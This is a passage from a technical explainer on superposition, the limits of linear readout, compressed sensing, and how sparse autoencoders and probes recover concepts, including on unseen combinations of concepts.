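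Shi and colleagues state the equivalent result that the total squared error is at least σ²(m − d). The encoding y = z_1 − z_2 from the first section has one dimension and two concepts, so d/m is ½, the share of variance its best linear readout explained. The share can exceed d/m for some concepts, but only if it is lower for others. The bound on the average share also holds when the concepts have unequal variances, because we can rescale each concept to variance 1 and lengthen or shorten its encoding direction to compensate.

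In the illustration, the concepts are almost uncorrelated and d/m is about 0.4%, so the best linear readouts explain practically none of the variance. The same directions still detect concepts with 99.9% accuracy on a balanced test.

A concept that is active on 1 input in 10,000 has a variance of about 0.0001. The interference affects every input and has a variance of 0.024, 244 times as large. Using ⟨w_i, y⟩ directly as an estimate of z_i is therefore much worse than always guessing the average. Shi and colleagues show that, for directions of length 1, this unscaled readout has at least m/d times the total error of the best one.

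The best linear readout reduces the error by multiplying ⟨w_i, y⟩ by about 0.004, so it returns about 0.004 on average for an active concept instead of the correct value of 1. But it also shrinks the interference by the same factor, so active concepts still lie 6.4 standard deviations above absent ones on average, and a threshold of 0.002 detects them exactly as well as 0.5 did before. Small errors on the 9,999 inputs without the concept lower the explained variance, but they don't affect detection unless they reach the threshold.

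### When interference helps

Correlated concepts can escape the d/m bound. Suppose two concepts always have the same value and share one dimension, with w_1 = w_2 = 1/√2. Then y = (z_1 + z_2)/√2, and multiplying by w_1 gives a reading of

z_1/2 + z_2/2 = z_1.

The readout is exact, although half of the reading for concept 1 is interference from concept 2. If an unusual input has z_1 = 1 and z_2 = 0, both readings are ½, so the reading for concept 1 is too low and concept 2 seems to be partly present when it is absent.

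Prieto and colleagues show that this works more generally in a linear autoencoder that encodes with W and decodes with Wᵀ. If the concept values vary in at most d independent ways, the best such autoencoder reads every concept exactly, even when m is much larger than d. The signal for concept i is |w_i|² z_i and the interference is (1 − |w_i|²) z_i, so the two sum to z_i. Real concept values do not fit perfectly into d dimensions, but the error is small if a few common patterns account for most of their variation.

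To test this on realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. The concepts were the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding very common ones such as prepositions, and each had the value 1 if it appeared in the passage. The decoder added a constant to each reading ⟨w_i, y⟩ and replaced negative results with zero.

"Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members were too rare for the autoencoder to give them nearly independent dimensions. When one of these words was the only word in the input, the autoencoder hardly reconstructed it, but in real passages the autoencoder explained more than half of each word's variance. In 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", the other words made its reconstruction more accurate. "Christmas" on its own had a reconstructed value of only 0.2 instead of the correct 1, and words such as "December"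 and "Day" raised this value.

This comparison is stronger evidence for helpful interference than two of the paper's other results. In one, a linear decoder explained 98% of the variance of the names of the months, whose encoding directions were not orthogonal. That score does not show that correlations were responsible, because non-orthogonal directions can still allow exact readout if they are linearly independent. In the other, which used an autoencoder with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder explained at least half the variance of each of the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 words reached that cut-off only with a nonlinear decoder. A linear decoder could also have reached the cut-off for 522 uncorrelated words, since their shares of explained variance could add up to 800, enough for as many as 1,600 words at one half each.

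Whether a network uses helpful interference depends on its size and training. With 12 artificial concepts arranged in a cycle like the months, autoencoders with fewer than six dimensions placed related concepts close together. With six to ten dimensions, they mostly used pairs of opposite directions, as in y = z_1 − z_2, and relied on the ReLU to remove the interference. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, favours placing related concepts close together because the squared lengths of the encoding directions then add up to only about d, compared with about m if every concept has a direction of length close to 1.

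Linear readout can improve even when more concepts are active. When Prieto and colleagues used longer passages, each passage had more active words, which would increase interference if the words were independent. But the longer passages also had more regular word patterns, and a linear probe reproduced a larger share of the autoencoder's output.

### When the same interference does harm

Words that help reconstruct "Christmas" also raise its reading in passages where it does not appear. The autoencoder suppressed these false alarms with a negative constant and the ReLU, which made "Christmas" weaker in passages without the usual related words. In some cases the interference cancelled without this filtering. "December" raised the reading of "Christmas", but the contributions of all twelve months summed to nearly zero, so a passage that mentioned every month did not cause a false alarm.

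A readout that relies on context can also identify a passage's topic without identifying the word. Prieto and colleagues found that even words with less than 30% of their variance explained had encoding directions close to those of related words. In a small autoencoder, the words for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed separate groups, although many of these words were only partly recoverable. A probe for such a word could score well on ordinary text by detecting the words that usually appear with it.

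Such a probe becomes less reliable when the correlations change. Prieto and colleagues note that the weights reflect the correlations in the training data, so interference matches the signal less well on inputs that combine concepts differently. In their clearest example, words such as "barometric" improved the autoencoder's reconstruction of "mbar", a unit of air pressure, in every test passage that contained "mbar". The autoencoder could not reconstruct "mbar" in an unusual context.

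## Recovering concepts with nonlinear decoders

All the readouts so far weight the activations in the same way on every input. Nonlinear decoders can recover values that no such readout can, even from a single activation. Take the encoding y = z_1 − z_2 again, with each concept independently active with value 1 on a share p of inputs. The best linear readout explains half of each concept's variance, however rare the concepts are. Now estimate the first concept as ReLU(y) and the second as ReLU(−y). As Shi and colleagues point out, both estimates are exact unless both concepts are active, when y = 0 and the decoder reports neither. This happens with probability p², so the share of variance explained is

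1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This is 99% at p = 0.01, but it falls to 89% at p = 0.1 and 50% at p = 1/3, so the ReLU beats the linear readout only if the concepts are fairly rare.

A ReLU still does not lower the order of the number of dimensions needed to detect concepts, as the earlier corollary showed. Here, the rule "y is greater than ½" detects the first concept just as well without the ReLU. The ReLU improves only the estimate of the concept's value. When the first concept is absent, y is 0 or −1, depending on the second concept. The ReLU maps both values to 0, whereas a linear readout keeps them different.

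The same decoder works for the three encoding directions 120° apart, as long as only one concept is active. If the active concept has value t, its reading ⟨w_i, y⟩ is t and the other two readings are −t/2, which the ReLU sets to zero. The decoder fails when two concepts are active. For z = (1, 0.5, 0), the readings are 0.75, 0 and −0.75, so the decoder underestimates the first concept and misses the second.

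### Restricted isometry and ℓ1 minimisation

A better decoder can help only if the activations determine the concept values. The section on superposition gave a margin that ensures this, |Wv| ≥ γ|v| for every v with at most 2k nonzero entries. The restricted isometry property adds an upper limit. It requires, for some constant ρ below 1, that

(1 − ρ)|v|² ≤ |Wv|² ≤ (1 + ρ)|v|²

for every concept vector v with at most 2k nonzero entries. W then roughly preserves the distance between any two k-sparse concept vectors.

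This guarantees that the right answer is unique, but trying every possible support would take too long. ℓ1 minimisation, also called basis pursuit, avoids the search. Among all concept vectors z′ with Wz′ = y, it picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, |z′_1| + … + |z′_m|. This is a convex problem, which computers can solve efficiently. Vompa cites a theorem by Emmanuel Candès that this method recovers every k-sparse vector exactly if ρ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Small noise in the activations then causes only a small error.

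Candès, Terence Tao and David Donoho established the classical theorem of compressed sensing in 2006. As Garg and colleagues state it, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough for ℓ1 minimisation to recover every k-sparse concept vector exactly, given a suitable W. W can be chosen at random, because matrices of this size with normally distributed entries have the restricted isometry property with high probability.

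The three-concept example shows what ℓ1 minimisation does and when it fails. The kernel in this example consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 1), so the candidates are z + t(1, 1, 1) for any number t.

- For z = (1, 0, 0), the sum of absolute values is |1 + t| + 2|t|. It is smallest at t = 0, which gives the right answer.
- For z = (1, 0.5, 0), the sum is smallest at t = −0.5, which gives (0.5, 0, −0.5). This is wrong, but it also has two active concepts, so sparsity alone cannot rule it out.
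- If concept values cannot be negative, t cannot be below 0 in the second case, and the minimum is again at the right answer.

Vompa's guarantee for linear readout also needs only order k log m dimensions, but it is weaker than the guarantee for ℓ1 minimisation. It allows an error of ε and, for a single W, covers most inputs, whereas the ℓ1 guarantee has no error and covers every support with the same W. The constants also differ. In simulations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that recovery began at about d = 2k ln(m/k). For 100 active concepts out of a million, that would be about 1,840 dimensions, compared with 15,300 for Vompa's guarantee at ε = 0.5, although the lower figure extrapolates from much smaller simulations.

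Nearly orthogonal encoding directions are not enough to explain this advantage. Shi and colleagues discuss the Welch bound, which implies that some pair of unit-length directions must overlap by at least about 1/√d when m is much larger than d. This minimum is 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions, so an argument that multiplies the largest overlap by k, like the one behind Garg and colleagues' upper bound, can cover at most 32 active concepts at ε = 0.5. Restricted isometry concerns sums of directions instead of pairs, so it can hold for many more active concepts.

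### One pass of iterative soft thresholding

Practical decoders often allow a small mismatch between Wẑ and y, where ẑ is the estimate of the concept values. They minimise

½|y − Wẑ|² + λ(|ẑ_1| + … + |ẑ_m|),

where a larger λ favours estimates with fewer active concepts. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) starts from ẑ = 0 and repeats four steps, with a step size η.

1. Compute the residual r = y − Wẑ, the part of the activations that the current estimate does not explain.
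2. Take the inner product ⟨w_i, r⟩ of the residual with every encoding direction.
3. Add η⟨w_i, r⟩ to each ẑ_i.
4. Move every ẑ_i towards zero by ηλ, and set it to zero if it was closer to zero than that. If concepts cannot be negative, set negative values to zero too.

On the first pass the residual is y itself. For nonnegative concepts, this pass is therefore just a linear readout with b_i = w_i, up to scale, followed by a ReLU with a negative bias. The later passes improve on it because they subtract the concepts already found. If the encoding directions have length 1 and η = 1, the value of concept i before the threshold is

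ẑ_i + ⟨w_i, y − Wẑ⟩ = z_i + the sum over all other concepts j of (z_j − ẑ_j)⟨w_i, w_j⟩.

In a linear readout with b_i = w_i, concept j adds interference z_j⟨w_i, w_j⟩ to the readout of concept i. Here, the interference is proportional to the error in the estimate of z_j instead of to z_j itself. Once the estimate is 80% of the true value, a fifth of the interference remains. Other concepts then become easier to read, which improves the estimate of concept j.

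The table follows the three-concept example with true values (1, 0.5, 0), taking η = 1 and λ = 0, so the threshold only removes negative values.

| Pass | Before the threshold | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.75, 0, −0.75) | (0.75, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0.75, 0.375, −0.375) | (0.75, 0.375, 0) |
| 3 | (0.94, 0.375, −0.19) | (0.94, 0.375, 0) |
| 4 | (0.94, 0.47, −0.09) | (0.94, 0.47, 0) |

The decoder does not detect the second concept on the first pass because interference from the first concept exactly cancels it. The decoder detects it on the second pass, once most of the first concept has been removed from the residual, and the estimates converge to the true values.

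Repetition would not help without the threshold, because each pass would be linear and the estimates would converge to (0.5, 0, −0.5), the output of the best linear readout. The threshold keeps the third concept's estimate at zero, so its incorrect negative reading never feeds back into the residual.

In larger problems, λ has to be positive to stop weak interference from activating absent concepts, but this makes the estimates too small. For example, a concept that is active alone with value z_i gets an estimate of z_i − λ. FISTA, a faster variant, minimises the same objective but extrapolates from the last two estimates before each pass.

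Two other methods work on the residual. Iterative hard thresholding uses the same update but then keeps the k largest values unchanged and sets the rest to zero. This avoids the shrinkage but requires a choice of k. Matching pursuit adds one concept at a time. At each step, it finds the encoding direction with the largest inner product with the residual and subtracts that concept's contribution from the residual. A version called orthogonal matching pursuit also refits the values of all selected concepts after each choice. In the example, if only positive values are allowed, it selects concept 1 and then concept 2, and the refit gives exactly (1, 0.5, 0).

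### Sparse autoencoders as a single pass

A sparse autoencoder replaces these iterations with one pass through a trained encoder. The usual encoder computes h_i = ReLU(⟨b_i, y⟩ + c_i) for each concept i, where c_i is a constant. The decoder rebuilds the activations as a sum of dictionary directions weighted by the h_i. Training adjusts the b_i, the c_i and the dictionary directions together so that the reconstruction is accurate and few h_i are nonzero. Another common type, the TopK encoder, keeps the k largest weighted sums and sets the others to zero.

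*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes this as amortised sparse inference. Training learns one function for all activation vectors, so there is no need to solve a new optimisation problem for each one. The drawback is the amortisation gap, the difference between the encoder's output and the best sparse estimate for the same dictionary. This gap disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough.

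Researchers disagree about whether the limits of linear readout apply to such an encoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues write that sparse autoencoders perform nonlinear inference, and attribute some of their errors to amortisation. Vompa counts sparse autoencoders, including those with TopK encoders, as linear decoders, based on Garg and colleagues' corollary. Both descriptions are defensible for ReLU encoders, because the ReLU improves estimates of a concept's value but not detection of the concept.

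Vompa's argument does not carry over to TopK encoders, because the corollary assumes that the activation function acts on each output separately. In a TopK encoder, whether an output is kept depends on the other outputs. A small example shows that this matters. Let three concepts have the encoding directions 1, 2 and 3 in a single dimension. Each concept is 0 or 1 and at most one is active, so y is 0, 1, 2 or 3. An encoder computes the following three weighted sums, keeps the largest and applies a ReLU to it.

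| y | Active concept | y − ½ | 2y − 2 | 3y − 4½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −½ | −2 | −4½ |
| 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 | −1½ |
| 2 | 2 | 1½ | 2 | 1½ |
| 3 | 3 | 2½ | 4 | 4½ |

The encoder identifies the active concept in every row. No threshold on y can detect concept 2, because y = 2 lies between 1 and 3. The sum for concept 2 is larger when concept 3 is active than when concept 2 is. The encoder detects concept 2 by comparing its sum with the other sums on the same input.

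A TopK encoder can therefore detect concepts that no linear rule detects. In this example it reduces the number of dimensions only slightly, since thresholds could detect the same concepts in two dimensions with the encoding directions arranged around a circle. It remains open whether competition between outputs substantially lowers the number of dimensions needed when many concepts are active, so the corollary neither confirms nor refutes Vompa's classification.

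An encoder can also choose the right concepts but estimate their values incorrectly. With the three directions 120° apart and b_i = w_i, the inputs (0.1, 1, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.4) both give a reading of −0.4 for concept 1. A TopK encoder with k = 2 correctly keeps concept 1 on the first input, where the reading for concept 3 is even lower, and drops it on the second. But on the first input it gives concept 1 a value of −0.4 instead of 0.1, and a ReLU applied afterwards would set that value to zero. Adding a constant to all three readings would prevent this without correcting the value.

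### The provable gap

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that an encoder with one linear layer and a nonlinearity cannot match the best sparse inference for all k-sparse inputs. The theorem assumes that m exceeds d, that k is at least 2, and that W has the restricted isometry property, which ensures that a better decoder exists. They explain that the encoder's weighted sums span at most d dimensions, too few to give every concept its own dimension.

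For a ReLU encoder, the rank argument from the section on superposition gives a short proof. Suppose the encoder returned every value exactly.

- When no concept is active, output i must be 0, so c_i is at most 0.
- When concept i alone is active with value 1, the output must be 1, so ⟨b_i, w_i⟩ = 1 − c_i, which is at least 1.
- When concept j is also active with value 1, output i must still be 1, so ⟨b_i, w_j⟩ = 0.

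The off-diagonal entries of BᵀW are then all zero and the diagonal entries are all positive, so BᵀW has rank m. This is impossible with only d activations. The last step requires two concepts to be active together, which is why k must be at least 2 and why the ReLU was exact for concepts that are never active together.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap. For y = z_1 − z_2 with p = 0.01, the ReLU loses only 1% of each concept's variance, because the inputs on which it fails are rare. O'Neill and colleagues therefore measured the gap on artificial data with m = 16 concepts, d = 8 dimensions and exactly k = 3 active concepts. They compared an ordinary encoder with encoders that have an extra hidden layer and with iterative sparse coding. They scored each method by matching each true concept with one output and averaging the absolute correlations.

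- When they trained the encoders on the true concept values, the widest hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the ordinary encoder.
- When they fixed the true dictionary and trained the encoders to reconstruct the activations, a hidden layer improved the score by nearly 10%. Starting from the ordinary encoder's estimate and optimising it separately for each input gave the best result.
- When the methods had to learn the dictionary as well, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the others.

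The first comparison is the clearest evidence for the theorem, because it involves no dictionary and the two kinds of encoder differ only in their hidden layer. The gap was wider in a larger test with 1,000 concepts, 200 dimensions and 20 active concepts. The advantage of sparse coding is harder to interpret, because the concept values came from a normal distribution and about half of them were negative. Sparse coding can output negative values, but an encoder that ends in a ReLU cannot, which may explain part of the advantage. O'Neill and colleagues did not test TopK encoders.

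O'Neill and colleagues also trained three kinds of encoder on activations from one layer of GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, each with a dictionary of 16,896 directions. GPT-4o, a larger language model, described each of 500 randomly chosen directions per method, and a second copy used the description to predict which texts would activate that direction. The median score for these predictions was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for both the ordinary encoder and iterative sparse coding. This result casts doubt on the worry that more powerful encoders find less interpretable concepts. It doesn't show that iteration improves interpretability, though they suspect that their sparse coding method was poorly tuned.

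### Putting the iterations back

If the single pass is the problem, one remedy is to build the iterations into the autoencoder and train everything together. MP-SAE, which Valérie Costa and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses matching pursuit as its encoder. The encoder selects a concept, subtracts its contribution from the residual and repeats. Ideally, it would take as many steps as there are active concepts, but that number is usually unknown.

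Vompa's IHT-SAE avoids this by starting from a TopK estimate and refining it with iterative hard thresholding. Each iteration computes the residual, uses it to update all values with a learned step size, keeps at most the k largest, and applies a ReLU. The updates use the decoder's dictionary, so they have the same objective as the reconstruction. The number of iterations does not depend on k.

Vompa compared the methods on the vision model CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B, with k = 32 and a dictionary four times as large as the layer. He measured how much of the activations' variance the autoencoder reconstructed, and how much the model's loss increased (less is better) when the reconstruction replaced the original activations.

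| Encoder | CLIP, variance explained | CLIP, increase in loss | Qwen3-4B, increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, single pass | 70.0% | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 iterations | 75.1% | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 8 iterations | 75.8% | 0.023 | 0.125 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 iterations | 75.8% | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 iterations | 76.2% | 0.020 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, four iterations of hard thresholding roughly halved the increase in loss, and further iterations added little. On Qwen3-4B, four iterations made no clear difference and eight or sixteen made the result worse, while matching pursuit cut the increase by more than half. All the encoders explained about 99.9% of the variance in Qwen3-4B's activations, so this measure barely distinguishes them on that model.

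Vompa's explanation is that a few values in the language model are far larger than the rest. Matching pursuit removes these first, before they can distort the estimates of the smaller ones. The values in CLIP are closer in size, so the choice of method matters less. This is plausible, but two models are too few to test it well. The iterative encoders also use far more computation than the single-pass one, since each iteration of hard thresholding takes about as much as the whole TopK encoder.

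### Known and unknown dictionaries

An autoencoder that reconstructs activations better has not necessarily found the network's concepts. The guarantees for ℓ1 minimisation assume that the decoder already has the dictionary W, but researchers studying a trained network must learn the dictionary from its activations. Classical dictionary learning alternates between estimating the concept values for the current dictionary, for example with FISTA, and adjusting the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error. The restricted isometry property helps with the estimation step but does not ensure that the alternation finds the true directions.

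Even perfect inference returns wrong concepts if the dictionary is wrong. For example, a decoder that used the reversed directions −w_1, −w_2 and −w_3 from the section on superposition would reconstruct the activations perfectly but report concepts 2 and 3 on an input that contains only concept 1.

For real networks the true concepts are unknown, so Klindt and colleagues recommend judging the result by how interpretable it is. They cite early experiments on word embeddings in which people saw several words that activate the same entry, plus one that did not belong, and had to spot the odd one out. In a 2015 study by Manaal Faruqui and colleagues, people were right 57% of the time with the original embeddings and 71% with sparse codes, so sparse coding evidently makes the entries easier to understand. But a dictionary can be interpretable without matching the directions the network uses, for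 instance if one of its directions merges two concepts that usually occur together.

Experiments with known concepts suggest that the dictionary often matters more than the encoder. In O'Neill and colleagues' tests, optimising the estimate for each input was the best method when the true dictionary was available. With the dictionary learned by the sparse autoencoder, it did about as well as the autoencoder's own encoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found the same pattern, including on new combinations of concepts. Replacing a trained encoder with FISTA hardly improved recovery when the dictionary stayed the same, but with the true dictionary, FISTA's recovery was nearly perfect.

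## Experiments with unseen combinations of concepts

Probes and sparse autoencoders learn from examples that rarely cover every combination of concepts. A monitor trained on ordinary conversations may later have to recognise a concept in combinations that were absent from its training data. In superposition, a linear probe that made no errors in training can still fail on such inputs, because the training data may have covered only one side of a fold.

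### A probe trained on two of three pairs

We return to the three encoding directions 120° apart, with two concepts active at a time and values uniform between 0 and 1. We train a probe to detect whether z_1 is above 0.5, using inputs with concepts 1 and 2 active and inputs with concepts 2 and 3 active. Concepts 1 and 3 never occur together in the training data.

The correct boundary consists of two straight segments, one in each piece that contains concept 1. The training inputs reach only the segment between w_1 and w_2, so a straight line can follow it exactly. Only one line does:

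y_1 + y_2/√3 = 0.5.

Substituting the formulas for the two activations shows what this probe measures on any input:

y_1 + y_2/√3 = z_1 − z_3.

When concepts 1 and 2 are active, z_3 is zero and the reading is z_1. When concepts 2 and 3 are active, the reading is −z_3, which is never above 0.5. The probe is therefore right on every training input. On the unseen pair, concepts 1 and 3, the reading is z_1 − z_3, so the probe detects concept 1 only if this difference is above 0.5. An input with z_1 = 0.9 and z_3 = 0.6 gives a reading of 0.3, so the probe misses concept 1.

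When the values are uniformly distributed, z_1 − z_3 is above 0.5 on an eighth of these inputs, while z_1 is above 0.5 on half of them. The probe detects 25% of the positives and has no false positives, so its accuracy is 62.5%. The table compares it with the rule y_1 > 0.25 from the section on superposition.

| Rule | Concepts 1 and 2 | Concepts 2 and 3 | Concepts 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 + y_2/√3 > 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |
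| y_1 > 0.25 | 87.5% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Always "no" | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Adding the missing pair to the training data would therefore help, but only by making the probe less accurate on the pair it had classified perfectly.

The probe's reading is still informative on the unseen pair. Its AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is 0.85. The AUC is the probability that a random positive input gets a higher reading than a random negative one. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0 raises the accuracy on this pair to 75%, the most that any threshold on this reading can achieve.

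The probe's accuracy on the unseen pair depends on the geometry of the vectors. If w_1, w_2 and w_3 have length 1, and w_2 and w_3 lie on opposite sides of w_1, each at an angle φ to it, the probe measures z_1 + 2 cos φ × z_3 on that pair. At 100° the weight on z_3 is only −0.35 and the accuracy is 83%. At 90° the weight is zero, because w_2 and w_3 point in opposite directions and w_1 lies outside their span.

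Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive a formula for the accuracy at any pair of angles for which the three pieces don't overlap. At 120° it gives 75% instead of 62.5%, because they make w_1 twice as long as the other two directions. Concept 3 then interferes half as much relative to the signal, and the probe tests whether z_1 − z_3/2 is above 0.5. They also point out that all the errors are missed positives. If the concept is a sign of danger, these are the worse kind of error because the monitor raises no alarm.

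### The same failure without superposition

A probe can also fail on the unseen pair when the map from concepts to activations is invertible. Suppose the layer has three dimensions and the encoding directions are orthogonal, so that the activations are simply the concept values. With the same training data, every rule of the form

z_1 + a z_3 > 0.5, with a no greater than 0.5,

is right on all training inputs. The inputs with concepts 1 and 2 fix the weights on those two concepts, but they don't involve z_3. The inputs with concepts 2 and 3 only require that concept 3 never pushes the reading above the threshold on its own.

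The training data thus leave *a* undetermined within this range. At *a* = 0 the probe is perfect on the unseen pair, and at *a* = −1 it scores 62.5%, as in two dimensions. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit such a probe, favors a negative value because concept 3 occurs in the training data only when concept 1 is absent, so a negative weight on concept 3 makes the probe more confident about inputs that are in fact negative.

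A drop in accuracy on new combinations is therefore not evidence of superposition. The two cases differ in whether a better linear probe exists. With three dimensions, adding examples of the missing pair forces a to be 0 and makes the probe perfect. With two dimensions, only a = −1 fits the original data, and no linear probe is right on all three pairs.

### A larger test with known concepts

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran the same kind of test on artificial data with up to 10,000 concepts. They drew the entries of W from a normal distribution and scaled each row to length 1. Each input has k active concepts with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the label is again whether z_1 is above 0.5.

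To create unseen combinations, they divided the concepts into two halves. In the training data, concept 1 occurs only with other concepts from the first half, but inputs without concept 1 can contain any of the other concepts. In the test data for unseen combinations, concept 1 is always active and all the other active concepts come from the second half. The test inputs are therefore new combinations of concepts that all occur in training.

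They compared several ways of decoding the activations:

- FISTA with the true dictionary W. This "oracle" shows what sparse inference can achieve when the encoding directions are known.
- DL-FISTA, which combines FISTA with classical dictionary learning.
- Four sparse autoencoders, with ReLU, TopK, JumpReLU and matching-pursuit encoders. (JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.)
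- A linear probe. For recovery of all the concepts, this is a regression from activations to the true concept values, so it has access to labels that the dictionary methods don't use.

They scored recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the average of the same kind of matched correlations that O'Neill and colleagues used. To measure accuracy, they trained a logistic classifier on each method's output to predict the label, and tested it on both seen and unseen combinations.

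In the main comparison, k was 10 and there were 5,000 training inputs. The number of dimensions was 2k ln(m/k), or 47 for m = 100 concepts and about 140 for m = 10,000.

| Method | Recovery (MCC) | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| FISTA, true dictionary | At least 0.95 on seen combinations | About 97% at all sizes |
| DL-FISTA | High for few concepts, about 0.3 for 10,000 | 92% while dictionary learning works, below the linear probe for many concepts |
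| Sparse autoencoders | 0.2 to 0.5 | No consistent advantage over raw activations |
| Linear probe | Below 0.1 for 10,000 concepts | 83% where DL-FISTA has 92% |

The first row is the most important result for linear accessibility. The activations still determine whether z_1 is above 0.5 on almost all unseen combinations, and a nonlinear decoder with the right dictionary can recover this from them. Information lost in the encoding therefore does not explain why the other methods fail.

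The collapse in the linear probe's recovery score is expected. As an earlier section showed, linear readouts of m uncorrelated concepts from d dimensions explain at most d/m of the variance on average. The average correlation therefore cannot exceed √(d/m), which is about 0.12 for 10,000 concepts in 140 dimensions, so no linear method could have scored much higher than this probe.

However, the linear probe did well on the single concept in the label. With 10,000 concepts, its MCC was 0.07, but its AUC for concept 1 on unseen combinations was about 0.93. Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe this as a case where a score for a single task hides a failure to identify the concepts, which is true of the concepts as a whole. But the AUC is the more relevant figure for a monitor of concept 1, which doesn't need to identify the other 9,999.

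### How much of the probe's loss comes from superposition

In a separate comparison with 100 concepts, the linear probe was right on 68% of the unseen combinations, against 88% for DL-FISTA. Always answering "no" would score 50%. Some of the probe's errors come from the training data rather than the folded geometry.

We can roughly estimate how accurately concept 1 can be read with its own encoding direction, scaled so that ⟨b_1, w_1⟩ = 1. Nine other concepts interfere with the reading. Each has an average squared value of 1/3, and its overlap with concept 1 has a variance of about 1/47. The interference therefore has a variance of 9 × 1/3 × 1/47 = 0.064 and a standard deviation of 0.25. If it is normally distributed, a threshold of 0.5 would give the right answer on about 80% of inputs.

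A fixed linear readout could therefore have avoided at least 12 of the trained probe's 32 percentage points of error. As in the three-dimensional example, negative weights on the concepts in the second half reduce the training loss, because those concepts occur in training only when concept 1 is absent. In the test data, they always accompany concept 1, so the negative weights lower the probe's output for concept 1. Concept 1 is always active in the test data, so the label is also positive more often than in training, and a threshold suited to the training data may be too high.

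The same calculation suggests why the linear probe stays accurate with many concepts. With 10,000 concepts, there are about 140 dimensions but still only nine interfering concepts. The standard deviation falls to 0.15, and the simple readout would be right on about 88% of unseen combinations. Training a probe on all combinations would have separated the effect of superposition from the effect of the training data more directly.

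### Too few examples per concept

Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning a dictionary for many concepts is the main open problem. DL-FISTA matched the oracle with 100 concepts and enough data, but its recovery score fell to 0.3 with 10,000 concepts. However, this comparison used 5,000 training inputs regardless of the number of concepts. With 10 concepts active per input, each of the 10,000 concepts was active in only about five inputs.

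In their own experiment on the amount of training data, with 100 concepts, DL-FISTA's recovery score rose from about 0.5 after 100 training inputs (about 10 active examples per concept) to 0.98 after 1,000 (about 100 per concept). With 5,000 concepts and 5,000 inputs, each concept again had only about 10 examples, so poor recovery would be expected whether or not the method could handle 5,000 concepts in principle.

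The learned directions support this reading. With 5,000 concepts, their average cosine with the true directions was only 0.2 to 0.35, both for DL-FISTA and for the autoencoders. Random directions would match about as well, since the closest of 5,000 random vectors in about 124 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.3 with any given direction.

More data did not help the autoencoders in the same way. With 100 concepts and up to 100,000 training inputs, the recovery scores of the ReLU and TopK autoencoders levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45, while that of the JumpReLU autoencoder fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. The autoencoders' classifiers were also less accurate than the linear probe on unseen combinations at every amount of data. Something other than a lack of examples must be limiting these autoencoders.

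### Is the dictionary or the encoder at fault?

An autoencoder can fail because its dictionary contains the wrong directions, or because its encoder activates the wrong concepts even though the directions are right. To separate these causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. They ran FISTA once starting from zero and once starting from the original encoder's output.

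In the main text, all three variants had similar recovery scores, between about 0.15 and 0.4, while DL-FISTA with its own dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95. Starting from the encoder's output made no difference after 100 iterations, as expected for a convex problem. Correcting the lengths of the learned directions did not help either, so the errors were in where the directions pointed.

This is good evidence against the dictionaries of the ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders. The TopK autoencoder is an important exception, because its main problem was the encoder. With 100 concepts, its dictionary directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and 90% of them were close to a true direction. But only about half of the concepts that its encoder selected were active. When FISTA replaced the encoder and used the same dictionary, it recovered unseen combinations with a score of about 0.87,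 whereas the autoencoder's own output had levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 even on seen ones.

FISTA's sparsity setting λ also affects the comparison. The experiments used λ = 0.1, a thousand times the corresponding penalty in the autoencoders' training. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied λ, FISTA did best at about 0.5 for most autoencoders. In one case with 5,000 concepts, this raised its recovery score to about 0.4, compared with 0.25 for the original encoder. The true dictionary still did much better at every λ.

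A smaller experiment shows that a more powerful encoder is not enough to handle an unseen pair of concepts. In the setting with three concepts and two dimensions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 neurons to the encoder. It then recovered the concepts almost perfectly on the two pairs in the training data, but failed completely on the third because it assigned every input to one of the two training pairs. An encoder fitted to the training data can learn which concepts occur together there. FISTA does not learn this, since it solves the problem separately for each input.

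Even a poor dictionary can be a useful starting point for DL-FISTA. When DL-FISTA started from the TopK autoencoder's dictionary for 100 concepts, it raised the recovery score from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds of updates. It needed about 50 rounds to reach 0.94 from random directions. Starting from the ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries took 20 to 50 fewer rounds than starting from random directions.

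### Two accounts of the same failure

Barin-Pacela and colleagues give different causes for the failure in different published versions of this work. In their abstract for the UAI conference of August 2026, they attribute it to one-pass inference. They state that this source of error dominates all others, and that solving for each input separately substantially improves performance on unseen combinations, even with an autoencoder's dictionary. In the revised text of October 2026, they attribute the failure to the dictionary and state that replacing the encoder does not close the gap. They make the same two claims in their abstract for the ICML 2026 conference.

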